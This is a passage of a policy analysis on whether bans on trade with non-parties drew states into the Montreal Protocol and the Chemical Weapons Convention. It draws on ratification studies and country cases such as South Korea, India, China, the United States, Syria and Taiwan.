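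Hagen and Schneider then simulated the world economy as 15 regions and checked all 32,767 possible coalitions. In one set of runs, they assumed that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage. Without tariffs, a coalition with 32% of the world's GDP was stable. If that coalition introduced tariffs and outsiders retaliated, cooperation collapsed. Yet with a tariff of 6%, a coalition of all 15 regions was also stable, because any region that left would face tariffs from the other 14. Across the range of damage estimates they tried, the smallest stable coalition under retaliation had well over half of the world's GDP. In a summary of the 2021 published version, they add that sanctions cannot succeed unless both Europe and the United States belong to the coalition.

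Their tariffs apply to all goods, so they probably overstate the danger for a treaty with a narrow ban. A country that lost access to CFCs could do little harm by refusing to sell CFCs in return, so it would have to retaliate against unrelated goods and risk a wider trade dispute. But a few countries that supply something everyone needs may have more power than their share of GDP suggests, and a uniform tariff on all goods does not capture this.

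A ban also has to be practical to enforce at the border, and how precise it must be depends on its purpose. If the members want to stop leakage, they need to know how each product was made. Barrett considers this close to impossible for a climate treaty, since two identical goods from the same country can cause very different emissions, depending on where the factories got their electricity. A ban meant only to put pressure on outsiders can be cruder, because it does not have to match the harm each product caused. But a crude ban hits more trade, costs the members more, and is harder to defend as fair, so outsiders are more likely to retaliate.

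### What to check in each case

Five things determine whether a ban on trade with non-parties is likely to bring states in:

- Dependence on the members' goods: how much an outsider would lose if the members stopped selling to it or buying from it, compared with what it saves by staying out.
- The members' own cost: what they would lose by carrying out the ban, how much leakage it would prevent, and whether the members that gain could compensate those that lose.
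- The size of the first coalition: whether it controls enough of the relevant trade to be past the tipping point when the ban starts. A few large suppliers may count for more than many small states.
- Substitutes: whether outsiders could buy the goods elsewhere, make their own or, in the case of AI, run a stolen model. Substitutes for the activity that the treaty restricts have the opposite effect, because they make joining cheaper.
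- Detection: whether officials can recognise the banned goods and tell where they end up, at a cost the members will accept.

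## Did the trade bans bring countries into the Montreal Protocol?

The trade bans probably helped bring South Korea into the Montreal Protocol, and perhaps other countries with large exports to the parties. They were not enough to bring in India and China, which refused to join until the parties offered money. Economists have searched the ratification dates for signs that states influenced each other. Their results partly conflict, and nobody has separated the effect of the bans from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

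### Before and after London

Developing countries took little part in the early negotiations. They used few CFCs and were reluctant to limit their growth to solve a problem that richer countries had caused. The 1987 treaty included extra time for them to comply and the threat of trade bans, but very few apart from Mexico joined before the parties met in London in June 1990, according to the OECD study of the treaty's trade measures.

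The parties wanted other countries to join because of the CFCs and halons those countries might use later. In 1986 the United States used 364,000 tonnes of these chemicals, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, or about 1.5 kilograms per person. China used 46,600 tonnes, or roughly 40 grams per person, and India used 2,390 tonnes, or 3 grams per person. China and India had nearly 40% of the world's people. If they had bought refrigerators and air conditioners on the American scale and filled them with CFCs, they would have offset most of the cuts made elsewhere.

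In London the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays Article 5 countries the "agreed incremental costs" of complying. These are the extra costs that the treaty causes, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Countries outside Article 5 provide most of the money, in proportions based on their UN contributions. The parties set an initial budget of $160 million for 1991–93, then $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99. A committee of fourteen, half from each group of countries, approves the projects. If the committee has to vote, a project needs the support of two thirds of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can decide alone.

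Membership then rose fast. By September 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties. The 24 states still outside had a total of about 120 million people, out of more than five billion worldwide, and none made or used much of the chemicals. Most were newly formed states or countries at war. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, counted 170 parties in 1999.

The Fund, the export ban or both could explain this increase, since the London meeting also adopted the amendment that required every party accepting it to stop exporting CFCs to non-parties from 1993. A government deciding whether to join in 1991 or 1992 had a new offer of money and stood to lose its foreign suppliers if it stayed out. We can't tell from the timing alone which mattered more. Countries for which one of the two incentives was weak provide better evidence.

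### South Korea

South Korea is the strongest evidence that the trade bans brought countries in, because it could probably have done without the parties' CFCs and had little to gain from the Fund. Its own production of the controlled substances covered 36% of its use in 1989 and 52% in 1990. According to the OECD study, it could probably have become self-sufficient, in which case a ban on exports to it would have done little harm. Early estimates of what it would cost Korea to switch were much higher than the sums it could expect from the Fund.

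But Korea could not easily replace its export markets. Its electronics industry exported $13.5 billion worth of goods in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe, whose governments were already parties. Korea joined the Protocol in 1992.

The threat to these exports was less definite than the figure suggests. Electronics factories used CFCs mainly as solvents, so only the proposed ban on products *made with* CFCs would have covered most of their goods. The parties dropped that proposal in 1993, after Korea had joined. If the threat worked, it did so before anyone had established that customs officers couldn't enforce the ban. A new treaty could hardly rely on the same uncertainty, because governments now know what the study of that ban found.

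Korean manufacturers of refrigerators and car air conditioners faced a firmer threat, because both products were on the parties' list of banned imports.

The OECD study names six other reasons for joining, which applied to Korea as well as to other countries:

- concern for the ozone layer, which the public increasingly shared
- the prospect of money from the Fund
- technical help with substitutes
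- the ten extra years for developing countries
- pressure from exporting countries, because of the rule on how they counted their consumption
- signals from large multinational companies that they would replace the chemicals with newer technology

Some of these reasons to join were weaker for Korea than for most countries. Pressure from foreign suppliers mattered less as Korea's own production grew, and the counting rule behind that pressure was itself another of the treaty's trade measures. The benefits for developing countries also turned out to be unreliable. After Korea joined, it lost its Article 5 status because it used more than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. It regained the status in 1994, when it used 13,100 tonnes for about 45 million people, just under the limit. It then agreed to the parties' request that countries reclassified in this way not draw on the Fund. But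 the decision to join depended on what the government expected beforehand, and it may have expected more help than it got.

The signals from multinational companies are harder to discount. If Korea's customers and competitors were giving up CFCs, its electronics companies might have had to follow even without a trade ban. The switch also proved cheaper than many had feared. Texas Instruments, for example, redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs. Cheaper substitutes meant that Korea would give up less by joining, so a fairly mild threat might have been enough to persuade it.

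The argument that the bans led Korea to join is therefore based on what the country stood to lose and when it joined. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't show how the government weighed its reasons.

### India and China

India and China could also make their own CFCs, and their home markets were large enough to support the industry without exports. Both made clear that they would join only if they received adequate financial help. The parties raised the Fund's first budget from $160 million to $240 million to cover the two countries' accession. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

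So the bans alone did not bring India and China into the Protocol. However, while they were holding out, the only ban in force was on importing the chemicals themselves. We don't know whether they would have held out as long against the full set of restrictions that followed.

The bans may also have reduced how much money India and China demanded for joining, because a country that expects to lose trade by staying out is in a weaker position to bargain. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to treat the $80 million as proof that the bans were useless. The two countries also gave up little at first, since Article 5 countries did not have to freeze their use of CFCs until 1999. Between 1986 and 1994, China's use of CFCs and halons nearly doubled, to 90,900 tonnes, and India's nearly tripled, to 7,000 tonnes.

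Buyers in the main markets may already have been turning away from products that contained CFCs, which would have put some pressure on exporters such as Korea even without the treaty's bans. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, although Chinese companies that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. The parties' ban on imports of CFC refrigerators had not yet begun, so it cannot have caused the fall directly. China's experience later helped persuade it to bring its phase-out of CFCs and halons forward by five years, to 2005.

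The OECD study concludes that the Fund first brought in India and China, and that members then made up a large enough share of the world for the bans to make joining the best choice for practically everyone else. This sequence matches the tipping-point model and explains why small countries joined quickly although most of them could expect little money. But small countries might have followed India and China for other reasons, such as imitation or diplomatic pressure, and membership would have risen in much the same way.

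Paying countries to participate encouraged some of the new production that the trade bans were meant to prevent. According to the OECD study, some countries rapidly acquired capacity to produce the chemicals so that they would qualify for more compensation. The money was also slow to arrive, so the countries that joined in the early 1990s were mostly relying on a promise of payment. By mid-1997 the UN Development Programme, one of the four agencies that carry out the Fund's projects, had spent $62 million of the $158 million it had been allotted.

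### Countries that needed little persuading

Neither the bans nor the Fund explains much about why the treaty's first members joined. Several had limited CFCs before the treaty. In 1978 the United States banned CFC propellants in most spray cans, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that for some countries, including the United States, action on the ozone layer was worthwhile even if nobody else acted. The health benefits alone were large. Dutch and American researchers later estimated that skin cancer would become four times as common by 2100 without any limits on the chemicals. They calculated that the treaty as amended in 1992 would prevent 6,494 cases per million Americans in 2100. The rate in the 1990s was about 2,000 per million.

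American companies had commercial reasons to support a treaty. DeSombre explains that they expected increasingly strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same costs. Companies developing substitutes also stood to gain customers abroad. In October 1986 DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, announced that alternatives could be sold in volume within five years if the incentives were right.

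Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, go further and ask whether the cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s required any cooperation. They found that the cuts were entirely consistent with each country acting in its own interests and taking the behaviour of the others as given. National income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the differences between countries' cuts.

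If they are right, the original treaty mostly required cuts its members would have made anyway. But governments and companies may cut early because they expect a treaty, so the cuts of the late 1980s do not reliably show what would have happened without one. The economist Ulrich Wagner disputed the analysis in a 2009 reply. The claim also covers only the treaty's modest first stage, the 1987 text, which required industrial countries only to halve their CFC use by the late 1990s.

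The United States and Western Europe had their own reasons to join, so the treaty included the largest markets from the start. This made its threat to cut off trade with non-parties a serious one. The threat would have been much weaker if the treaty had also needed to persuade its largest markets to join.

### What the ratification dates reveal

If the bans worked as the tipping-point model predicts, each ratification should have made other countries more likely to ratify, especially those that traded heavily with the country that joined. Under free riding, countries would have become less likely to ratify as others joined. Economists have tested which pattern fits the Montreal Protocol.

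*Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) tested whether countries' decisions to ratify the protocol depended on each other. It used a correlated probit model, which estimates how a country's characteristics affect its probability of ratifying while allowing different countries' choices to be linked. The study rejected free riding as a motive for staying out and found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. It concluded that most countries acted without regard to what others did.

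This is the most direct statistical evidence against the bans having worked, but the test has two limits. It treats joining as a yes-or-no choice, which leaves out how long each country took to decide. Also, a government that expected nearly every country to join had reason to fear the bans before its own trading partners ratified. In the test, that government would seem to have ignored the bans even if they were the reason it joined.

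Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate whether one country's ratification sped up or delayed the ratifications of others, and how strongly. In his model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows with time. Economists call the decisions strategic complements if one country's ratification speeds up others, and strategic substitutes if it delays them, as free riding would. Wagner then simulated what would have happened under different conditions to explore the causes of the effect he found.

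Wagner found strong complementarity between countries' decisions to ratify. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on why states join environmental treaties, reports that countries' influence on one another shortened the average time to ratification by 12%, or 208 days. These figures imply that ratification took between four and five years on average. Wagner attributed the effect to trade and economic dependence, to reputation and links with other issues, and to a sense of fairness. Trade had the strongest influence, reducing the time to ratify by 11%.

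These results fit the tipping-point model much better than they fit free riding. But the effect is modest, because seven months is short in a process that took years, and speeding up a ratification is different from causing one that would otherwise never have happened. The estimate also does not isolate the effect of the bans, since a country that depends on trade with the United States may follow its lead on many treaties, whether or not they restrict trade. Measuring the bans' effect separately would require similar countries that faced no ban, and the treaty applied its bans to all non-parties at once.

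Neumayer (2002) studied six treaties and 175 countries. How much a country traded was related to whether it joined the Montreal Protocol, CITES (the endangered species treaty) and the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, all of which restrict trade. The relationship was not statistically significant for the Kyoto Protocol, the Convention on Biological Diversity or the Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms. We would expect this pattern if trade restrictions put pressure on trading countries. But six treaties are a small sample, and the Cartagena Protocol only partly fits the pattern, since it also regulates trade by requiring exporters to get the importing country's consent.

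A country is also more likely to ratify a treaty if its neighbours have. In a study of more than 200 environmental treaties, Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab (2020) estimated that the probability rises by as much as 80% if all its neighbours have ratified. Most of those treaties don't ban trade with non-parties, so a rush of ratifications does not by itself show that a trade ban caused it. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) applies a model similar to Wagner's to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020, allowing countries to differ and to leave treaties as well as join them. In its simulations, measures that strengthen complementarity can speed up the path to universal membership.

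Trade agreements can also encourage ratification. In *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) examined regional trade agreements, 44 of which require members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Montreal Protocol. Countries in trade agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments faster even without such clauses, though the effect was clearer with them. The researchers suggest that governments ratified sooner to avoid endangering their gains from freer trade. Because those gains come from far more goods than the Protocol's own bans cover, a country may have more to lose from annoying its trading partners than from losing access to CFCs.

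### Comparing hundreds of treaties

A different way to study the question is to compare treaties that restrict trade with treaties that don't. Morin and co-authors did this for 647 environmental treaties from 1945 to 2015 in a conference draft of *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, which they published in 2025. They counted each treaty's trade provisions and the countries that joined after it had taken effect. Their model has this form:

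log(expected accessions) = α + β × restrictive provisions + other factors

The basic version also includes the treaty's length in words, its age and the number of provisions that make trade freer. The estimate of β is 0.140. Because the model uses logarithms, each additional restrictive provision is associated with about 15% more expected accessions (e^0.140 ≈ 1.15), and five additional provisions are associated with about twice as many. Provisions that make trade freer showed no clear relationship with accessions.

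Morin and co-authors suggest that when a treaty shuts companies in non-parties out of a market, those companies press their governments to join. Their example is ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, which restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. The shipowners pressed their governments, and Belize, Honduras, Panama, Sierra Leone and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines reformed their fisheries practices and joined. Korea's electronics exporters had a similar motive to press their government to join the Montreal Protocol.

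The link weakens when the comparison accounts for who founded the treaty. Instead of the simple count, these tests use a restrictiveness index from 0 to 1, which gives more weight to provisions that directly affect trade.

| Additional factor in the comparison | Coefficient for restrictiveness | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 1.16 |
| Total GDP of the original members | 1.58 | 0.83 |
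| Total population of the original members | 1.36 | 0.81 |
| Number of original members | 1.04 | 0.60 |

The coefficient falls by more than a third when the comparison accounts for total GDP, and by nearly half when it accounts for total population. All three smaller coefficients are significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. Treaties founded by large economies may contain more trade restrictions and also attract more members for other reasons. If so, part of the original link comes from the founders' size rather than from the restrictions.

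The study also covers much more than bans on trade with non-parties. It counts limits on extracting natural resources as restrictive provisions, and 618 of the treaties contain them. Only 23 regulate imports from non-parties, and 32 regulate exports to them. So the 15% is an average over many kinds of rules, most of which don't distinguish between parties and non-parties.

This kind of comparison also can't establish cause. It includes each treaty only once, with one set of provisions, so it can't compare a treaty's membership before and after restrictions were added. Negotiators who want every country to join may include trade restrictions for that reason and also campaign harder for new members, and the campaigning could explain the growth. The study's finding that restrictive treaties tend to grow more is some reassurance that restrictions don't deter countries from joining, but it is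 weak evidence that a ban attracts them.

There is similar evidence that funding attracts members. In the same study, treaties with a funding mechanism had about two and a half times as many accessions as those without one, after allowing for trade provisions. Bellelli and colleagues report two other studies that found countries were more likely to ratify treaties that offered developing countries financial or technical help, or had a fund. These are also associations, but they fit the case of the Montreal Protocol, where India and China openly demanded such help.

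### Joining and complying

A ban on trade with non-parties puts no direct pressure on a country that has joined the Protocol but fails to carry out its obligations. As membership approached 100%, the remaining problems increasingly involved the treaty's own parties.

Smuggling was the main problem in the 1990s. Owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners in industrial countries still needed CFCs to service them, and smuggled CFCs cost less than the alternatives. Developing countries could still make and use CFCs legally, and industrial countries could make limited quantities for export to them. Recycled CFCs were exempt from the limits. Smugglers disguised their shipments as legal trade by labelling new CFCs as recycled, or by declaring that shipments were passing through a country and then selling them there. The OECD study gives an estimate of 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year,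 about half the European Union's total use of CFCs and halons in 1994.

DeSombre sees this black market partly as a side effect of how governments chose to carry out the treaty. The measures that made CFCs scarce and gave industry a reason to develop substitutes also made smuggling profitable. The later deadlines that had helped attract developing countries made the problem worse by keeping a legal supply available for years after the industrial countries had stopped.

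In 1997 the parties agreed that every country should license its imports and exports of the chemicals, starting in 2000 for most of the chemicals. They also prohibited countries that kept producing a chemical after their deadline from exporting used or recycled supplies of it. But they rejected a proposal to extend the ban on trade with non-parties to parties that failed to set up a licensing system.

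The parties to the Protocol usually respond to a breach with help. When Latvia, Lithuania and Russia missed their targets in the mid-1990s, the parties mainly recommended international assistance, though hints of trade restrictions may have helped bring Russia into compliance. A party can lose its rights and privileges under the treaty, but Lundberg and colleagues describe this as a measure for extreme cases.

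Lundberg and colleagues also found that after signing a new regional trade agreement, countries tended to use more ozone-depleting chemicals relative to their targets, although most stayed within their limits. The increase was smaller or disappeared if the agreement contained clauses on these chemicals. It made no difference whether the clauses were enforceable through the agreement's own procedure for settling disputes.

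The clearest recent breach was by China, which had refused to join without funding and became a party in 1991. As an Article 5 country, it had to end CFC production by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used atmospheric measurements to trace a rise in emissions of CFC-11, one of the original five CFCs, to eastern China. Lundberg and colleagues cite this as evidence that China had increased its production and use of the gas in violation of the treaty. The ban on trade with non-parties offered no remedy, since China was a party. Customs controls would also have been of limited use, because a factory can sell CFC-11 to a nearby foam manufacturer without sending anything across a border.

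## Did trade bans bring countries into the Chemical Weapons Convention?

The trade bans probably helped bring the United States into the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, because its chemical companies feared losing customers if the country stayed out. Little evidence suggests that the bans brought in any other country. Membership grew from 87 states when the treaty took effect in April 1997 to 193 today, but the late joiners that had chemical weapons joined after a war, a threat or a diplomatic deal. Israel has faced the bans from the start and still has not ratified.

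### What the bans cover

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are as weapons and how much industry needs them. Rautenbach and Kumar, who both work for the OPCW, explain the lists and the trade rules for each in *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| Schedule | Example | Civilian use | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saxitoxin, a nerve poison found in shellfish | Medical tests | Banned since April 1997 |
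| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Dyeing textiles | Banned since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Making plastics | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate |

Schedule 1 contains weapons agents such as sarin, along with ingredients for the last step of making them. A party may send these chemicals only to another party, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. It may have no more than one tonne in total for these purposes. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer, except for tiny medical shipments of saxitoxin, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state. Hardly anyone trades these chemicals commercially, so a non-party loses almost nothing from this ban.

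Schedule 2 lists ingredients with some commercial use. For the first three years, parties could sell them to a non-party that provided an end-use certificate, a written assurance of how the buyer would use the chemical. Since 29 April 2000, parties have not been allowed to sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties or buy from them, so the ban affects a non-party's exporters as well as its importers. The ban exempts products with a low concentration of the chemical and consumer goods packaged for retail sale.

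Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, and parties may still sell them to non-parties. The government of the receiving state must certify that the buyers will use the chemical only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on. It must also list the quantities, the uses, and the names and addresses of the users. The OPCW's *Provisions on Transfers of Schedule 3 Chemicals to States Not Party* (2001) exempts consumer goods and any product containing 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical. The OPCW has no right to inspect factories in a non-party, so the exporter must rely largely on assurances from a government that may want the chemical for weapons.

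The Convention's parties can update its schedules of chemicals without asking every state to ratify again. In 2019 they agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents, which Russia was accused of using against a former spy in England, to Schedule 1. No member became a non-party for the new chemicals, whereas dozens of countries became non-parties for newly listed chemicals when the Montreal Protocol's members amended their list.

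Enforcement depends on each party's own laws and customs officers. By July 2022, 158 of the 193 parties had adopted at least some legislation to carry out the treaty, and 35 had not reported any. Exporters and importers have also long declared quantities that do not match. Rautenbach and Kumar list innocent causes, such as clerical errors and shipments that arrive after the new year, but the mismatches also make a missing shipment harder to notice.

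### How much trade is at stake

The most useful figures come from the American debate over ratification. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) records a hearing on 15 April 1997, nine days before the Senate voted. Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, said that the United States exported about $61 billion of chemicals a year. The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, said the association had estimated a month earlier that staying out of the convention would cost at most $227 million in sales, which is less than 0.4% of those exports.

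The share probably differed in other countries and will have changed since, but Schedule 2 is small by design because it excludes chemicals that companies produce in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol is important to dye makers, but few governments would change their defence policy to secure it.

A ban on Schedule 3 chemicals would have put more pressure on countries outside the treaty. The negotiators left this possibility open by requiring the parties to consider, within five years of the treaty taking effect, whether they needed stricter measures. In May 2001 the parties asked their 41-member Executive Council to study the question and report back the following year.

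No ban followed, and Rautenbach and Kumar describe the same system of certificates some twenty years later. One likely reason is that the parties' own companies would have lost customers for common industrial chemicals. There were also fewer non-parties left to pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002) counts 145 parties by April 2002.

### Why the United States ratified

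Ronald Reagan's administration proposed the treaty in 1984, and George H. W. Bush's signed it in 1993. According to Senator Joe Biden, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, both administrations had insisted on trade restrictions to punish countries that did not ratify. By 1997, the United States still had not ratified, so the restrictions were about to apply to it.

US ratification needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate. In September 1996 the Senate's leaders called off a planned vote after weeks of criticism, some of which came from people who simply wanted to kill the treaty, according to Pell (1996), *Deferral of Action on Chemical Weapons Convention*. Under its minimum participation clause, the treaty was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary supplied that ratification on 31 October 1996, so the treaty would take effect on 29 April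 1997 with or without the United States. The Senate approved it on 24 April by 74 votes to 26.

The chemical industry lobbied hard for approval. Its supporters warned that American companies would suffer from restrictions meant for rogue states, an argument that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC* together with the figure of $600 million a year. The hearing record shows how the industry's estimate changed:

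| Date | The association's estimate |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1996 | Up to $600 million a year in lost exports |
| March 1997 | At most $227 million in lost sales |
| 15 April 1997 | $500–600 million in affected trade, counting both exports and imports |

Webber admitted at the hearing that the original claim needed correcting. The last figure is close to the first, but it includes imports. Not all trade affected by a ban is lost, because a company may find another customer or supplier. The record therefore doesn't support the claim of $600 million in lost exports, and the lower figure of $227 million is an upper limit.

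Helms also said that more than half of Webber's new figure came from one pesticide, amiton, which American companies sold mostly to countries that had not ratified. If he was right, those sales could continue as long as the United States and the buyers all stayed out, because the treaty doesn't restrict trade between non-parties. If the United States joined, the sales would have to end in 2000 unless the buyers had joined by then. Webber could not confirm or deny the claim. He promised an analysis, but it is marked as unavailable in the printed record.

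Webber worried more about the restrictions that might follow, and called the Schedule 2 trade the tip of the iceberg. Germany had announced new restrictions on trade with non-members from 29 April, and he feared that they would affect much of the $61 billion. Restrictions that broad would have gone well beyond the treaty, which for the first three years banned only Schedule 1 trade outright and required Germany to ask for end-use certificates for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. Helms doubted that European governments would put up barriers against their own companies' American plants. Foreign owners controlled a little under 30% of the association's roughly 190 members. But an exporter doesn't need to be certain of a loss to lobby against it. South Korea's electronics companies had faced a similarly uncertain threat from a ban that the Montreal Protocol's parties eventually dropped.

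Opponents mainly raised security concerns. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) pointed out that Iran, Syria, North Korea and Libya had not joined, and predicted that Russia was unlikely to ratify. (Russia and Iran both ratified that November.) Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told the committee that foreign inspectors could steal secrets. In a trial inspection, samples taken outside a rocket propellant plant had revealed classified information about how it worked. Supporters replied that companies could negotiate what inspectors saw, and that the United States was already destroying its own chemical weapons, so the treaty mostly required others to do the same.

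The treaty also faced economic objections. In a floor speech published by govinfo, an opponent put its direct cost to industry at more than $200 million a year, about as much as the highest estimate of lost sales in March. The Clinton administration disputed that the burden was heavy. It expected about 2,000 plants to file declarations, with more than 90% only having to fill in a three-page form, and inspectors to make about 40 routine visits a year.

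It is hard to tell how much the threat to exports influenced the vote. The bans were already in the treaty in September 1996, when the Senate was not ready to approve it. By the following April, a presidential election had passed, the treaty was about to take effect, and the administration had made concessions. The Senate attached 28 conditions, and on the day of the vote Bill Clinton wrote to the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other countries used it to spread chemical weapons or weaken export controls. Senator Chuck Hagel said at the hearing that national security would decide his vote and that commerce mattered much less.

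The industry also had other reasons for supporting the treaty. Webber said the industry had worked on it for about twenty years, starting long before American companies had any reason to fear exclusion. In its 15 April letter to Lott, the association's board argued that the treaty served the national interest and did not mention any loss of export sales.

Even so, the trade threat may have been decisive. All 100 senators voted, so approval required 67 votes, and the treaty would have failed if eight of its 74 supporters had voted no. The association's lobbying also made it harder for opponents to argue that the treaty was bad for business. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so it had little to gain by staying out, mainly avoiding the cost and risk of inspections. Even a fairly small loss of trade could therefore make joining the better choice. The same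 loss would have mattered much less to a government that wanted to keep its weapons.

### The growth after 1997

The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States was the 75th state to ratify. If so, another twelve ratified in the few days before the treaty took effect. Some may have been waiting for the Senate to vote, and others may have wanted to be members from the start. Another 58 had joined by April 2002. OPCW's *Report of the Third Special Session of the Conference* (2013) gives totals of 183 members in 2008 and 188 in 2013.

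The ban on Schedule 2 trade came into force while membership was growing fastest, so it may have encouraged some of these ratifications. But many governments had signed the treaty in 1993 and were still getting it through their parliaments. Most had no chemical weapons to give up and only a small chemical industry, so joining required little of them and staying out would have done them little harm. From 2003 the OPCW also ran a campaign to recruit the remaining states. Studies of ratification dates help to separate such causes for the Montreal Protocol, but they cover environmental treaties and not the Chemical Weapons Convention.

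Rautenbach and Kumar write that the trade measures have effectively promoted universal membership. They offer no evidence for this, and their wording closely follows the preamble to the parties' 2001 decision on Schedule 3. The preamble shows what the parties hoped the measures would do, but it is poor evidence that the measures worked.

### Why some states joined late

States that joined long after the ban took effect are a better test. Syria had been subject to the Schedule 2 ban for thirteen years before it joined, and Angola and Myanmar for fifteen. If the ban stayed the same throughout, something else must explain why they joined when they did.

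Libya announced in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and it joined the treaty early in 2004. American forces had overthrown Saddam Hussein in Iraq that spring, and American sanctions were keeping investment out of Libya's oil industry. People still disagree about whether the invasion or the sanctions weighed more with Muammar Gaddafi. The sanctions were a form of trade pressure, but unlike the treaty's bans, they threatened Libya's main source of income.

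Iraq joined in 2009, six years after the invasion. Its new constitution already committed the country not to develop or use chemical weapons. Joining helped the government show that it had broken with Saddam's programmes, and in December 2010 the UN Security Council lifted related restrictions dating from 1991. Here too, the broader restrictions probably mattered more than the ban on scheduled chemicals.

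Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) describes the decision as a response to Russian and American pressure and an attempt to avert air strikes by the United States and its allies. This is the clearest case of a state joining under threat of force. A chemical trade ban seems unlikely to have achieved the same result, since President Bashar al-Assad was fighting a civil war and presumably valued the weapons more than the imports he would have lost.

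Myanmar signed the convention in 1993 but only joined in 2015, during a political opening in which its government sought better relations with the West. Mizzima, a Myanmar news outlet, noted that the country had been accused of storing and using chemical weapons. In 2014, a court had sentenced five journalists to ten years in prison with hard labour over a report about an alleged chemical weapons factory. Joining gave the government a way to answer the accusations. It may also have wanted easier access to chemicals, but this would not explain why it waited fifteen years after the trade ban took effect.

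Angola's reasons are less clear. The country came out of a long civil war in 2002, attended the parties' 2013 conference as an observer, and joined in 2015. A government may take years to ratify a treaty it doesn't oppose, particularly if it has no chemical weapons and nobody at home is demanding action.

### Why four states stay out

As of April 2026, Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were still not parties to the convention, according to NTI, an American organisation that tracks weapons of mass destruction.

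Israel has a substantial chemical industry that sells abroad, so the bans should affect it more than any other holdout. It has hesitated to ratify while neighbouring states might keep chemical weapons. The government stays in touch with the OPCW. According to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025), six Israeli representatives attended the parties' 2024 conference as observers, and the ambassador made a statement. But after a quarter of a century without Schedule 2 trade, Israel still has not ratified. The loss may be too small to change its decision, or its exporters may do most of their business in other chemicals.

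Egypt has long refused to join the chemical treaty unless Israel joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would require Israel to give up its nuclear weapons. Each country therefore cites a weapon that the other may have as a reason for not joining. A trade ban on both does not resolve this, because neither would gain security by joining alone.

North Korea doesn't answer the OPCW's letters or invitations. South Korea's defence ministry has long estimated that the North has 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, which would make them a significant part of its deterrent. UN sanctions already restrict most of its foreign trade, so the treaty's bans add little. The states that other governments most want to disarm are often already under sanctions, which makes a further trade ban a weak threat.

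South Sudan appears to have no objection to joining. In OPCW's *South Sudan to Join Chemical Weapons Convention*, from 2017, its ambassador said the country "has no reason to sit on the fence". Nine years later it still hasn't joined, although it sends representatives to OPCW meetings. The country became independent in 2011 and civil war began in 2013, so its government has had more urgent problems. Because it has hardly any chemical industry, help with drafting laws and filing declarations would probably do more than a trade ban to get it to join.

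### Taiwan

Taiwan is not among the four, because the OPCW does not count it as a state. Like the United Nations, the OPCW treats the government in Beijing as China's representative. Only states can join the treaty, so Taiwan cannot, though its large chemical industry trades with most of the treaty's members.

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention has no exemption for non-parties that comply with its rules. Even if Taiwan passed every law the treaty requires, opened its factories to inspectors and published its trade figures, a party that treats it as a non-party would still have to refuse it Schedule 2 chemicals. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the exporter would need a certificate from the authorities in Taipei, whom most governments do not recognise.

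A member could instead treat Taiwan as part of China, which is a party, and allow the trade. But Beijing does not control Taiwan's factories, so it cannot declare their production or let inspectors in. Neither the ban nor the inspections meant to replace it would then cover the trade.

A ban can't persuade Taiwan to join, so its only possible purpose there is containment. It may even undermine containment, because a company that can't import a Schedule 2 chemical has a reason to produce it at home, where OPCW inspectors can't go. Exempting non-parties that accept inspection would avoid this, though Beijing would probably object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan like a state.

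### Members that keep or use chemical weapons

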